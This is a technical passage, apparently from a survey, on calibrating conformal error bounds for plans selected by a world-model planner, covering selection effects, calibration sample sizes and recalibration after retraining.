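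*Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) studies this problem for designed molecules. A model fitted to the training data is used to choose which molecules to test, so the test cases depend on the training data. *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (2022) found that standard uncertainty ranges contained the true value reasonably often on randomly chosen points, but their reliability varied widely on points the optimizer selected. An adapted conformal method stayed close to its target rate on both.

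Such corrections have to account for how the optimizer, the model and the training data together determine which cases are chosen. They also widen the uncertainty ranges as the chosen cases move away from the training data, so the range for an ambitious plan may be too wide to be useful.

When a planner compares only a few plans, a designer can set the error radius in advance to account for choosing the best one. Suppose a planner draws ten plans from the behaviour policy and executes the best. If each plan has at most a 0.5% chance of leaving its calibrated error radius, the selected plan has at most a 5% chance of doing so. Setting that radius requires at least 199 calibration trajectories. For 9,000 plans, the same 5% bound would require about 180,000. The bound doesn't apply to the cross-entropy method after its first round, because the method no longer samples from the behaviour policy.

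The designer can also calibrate on plans the planner itself chose, by running it on a sample of tasks, executing the chosen plans and recording their scores. Plans it later chooses for similar tasks are exchangeable with the recorded ones, as long as the designer applies the check only to finished plans. If the check operates inside the search, changing its threshold changes which plans the planner chooses, and the old calibration no longer applies. Calibration requires real executions, some of which will fail, and the designer has to repeat it whenever the planner or the model changes. The designer also can't calibrate on new kinds of task before they are available, a limitation that *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) acknowledges for its own failure detector.

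*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* instead repairs the model by repeatedly correcting the trajectories that the planner produces, adding them to the training data and retraining. The model gradually becomes more accurate where the planner tends to search, but each round changes both the plans and their scores, so any threshold then needs recalibrating.
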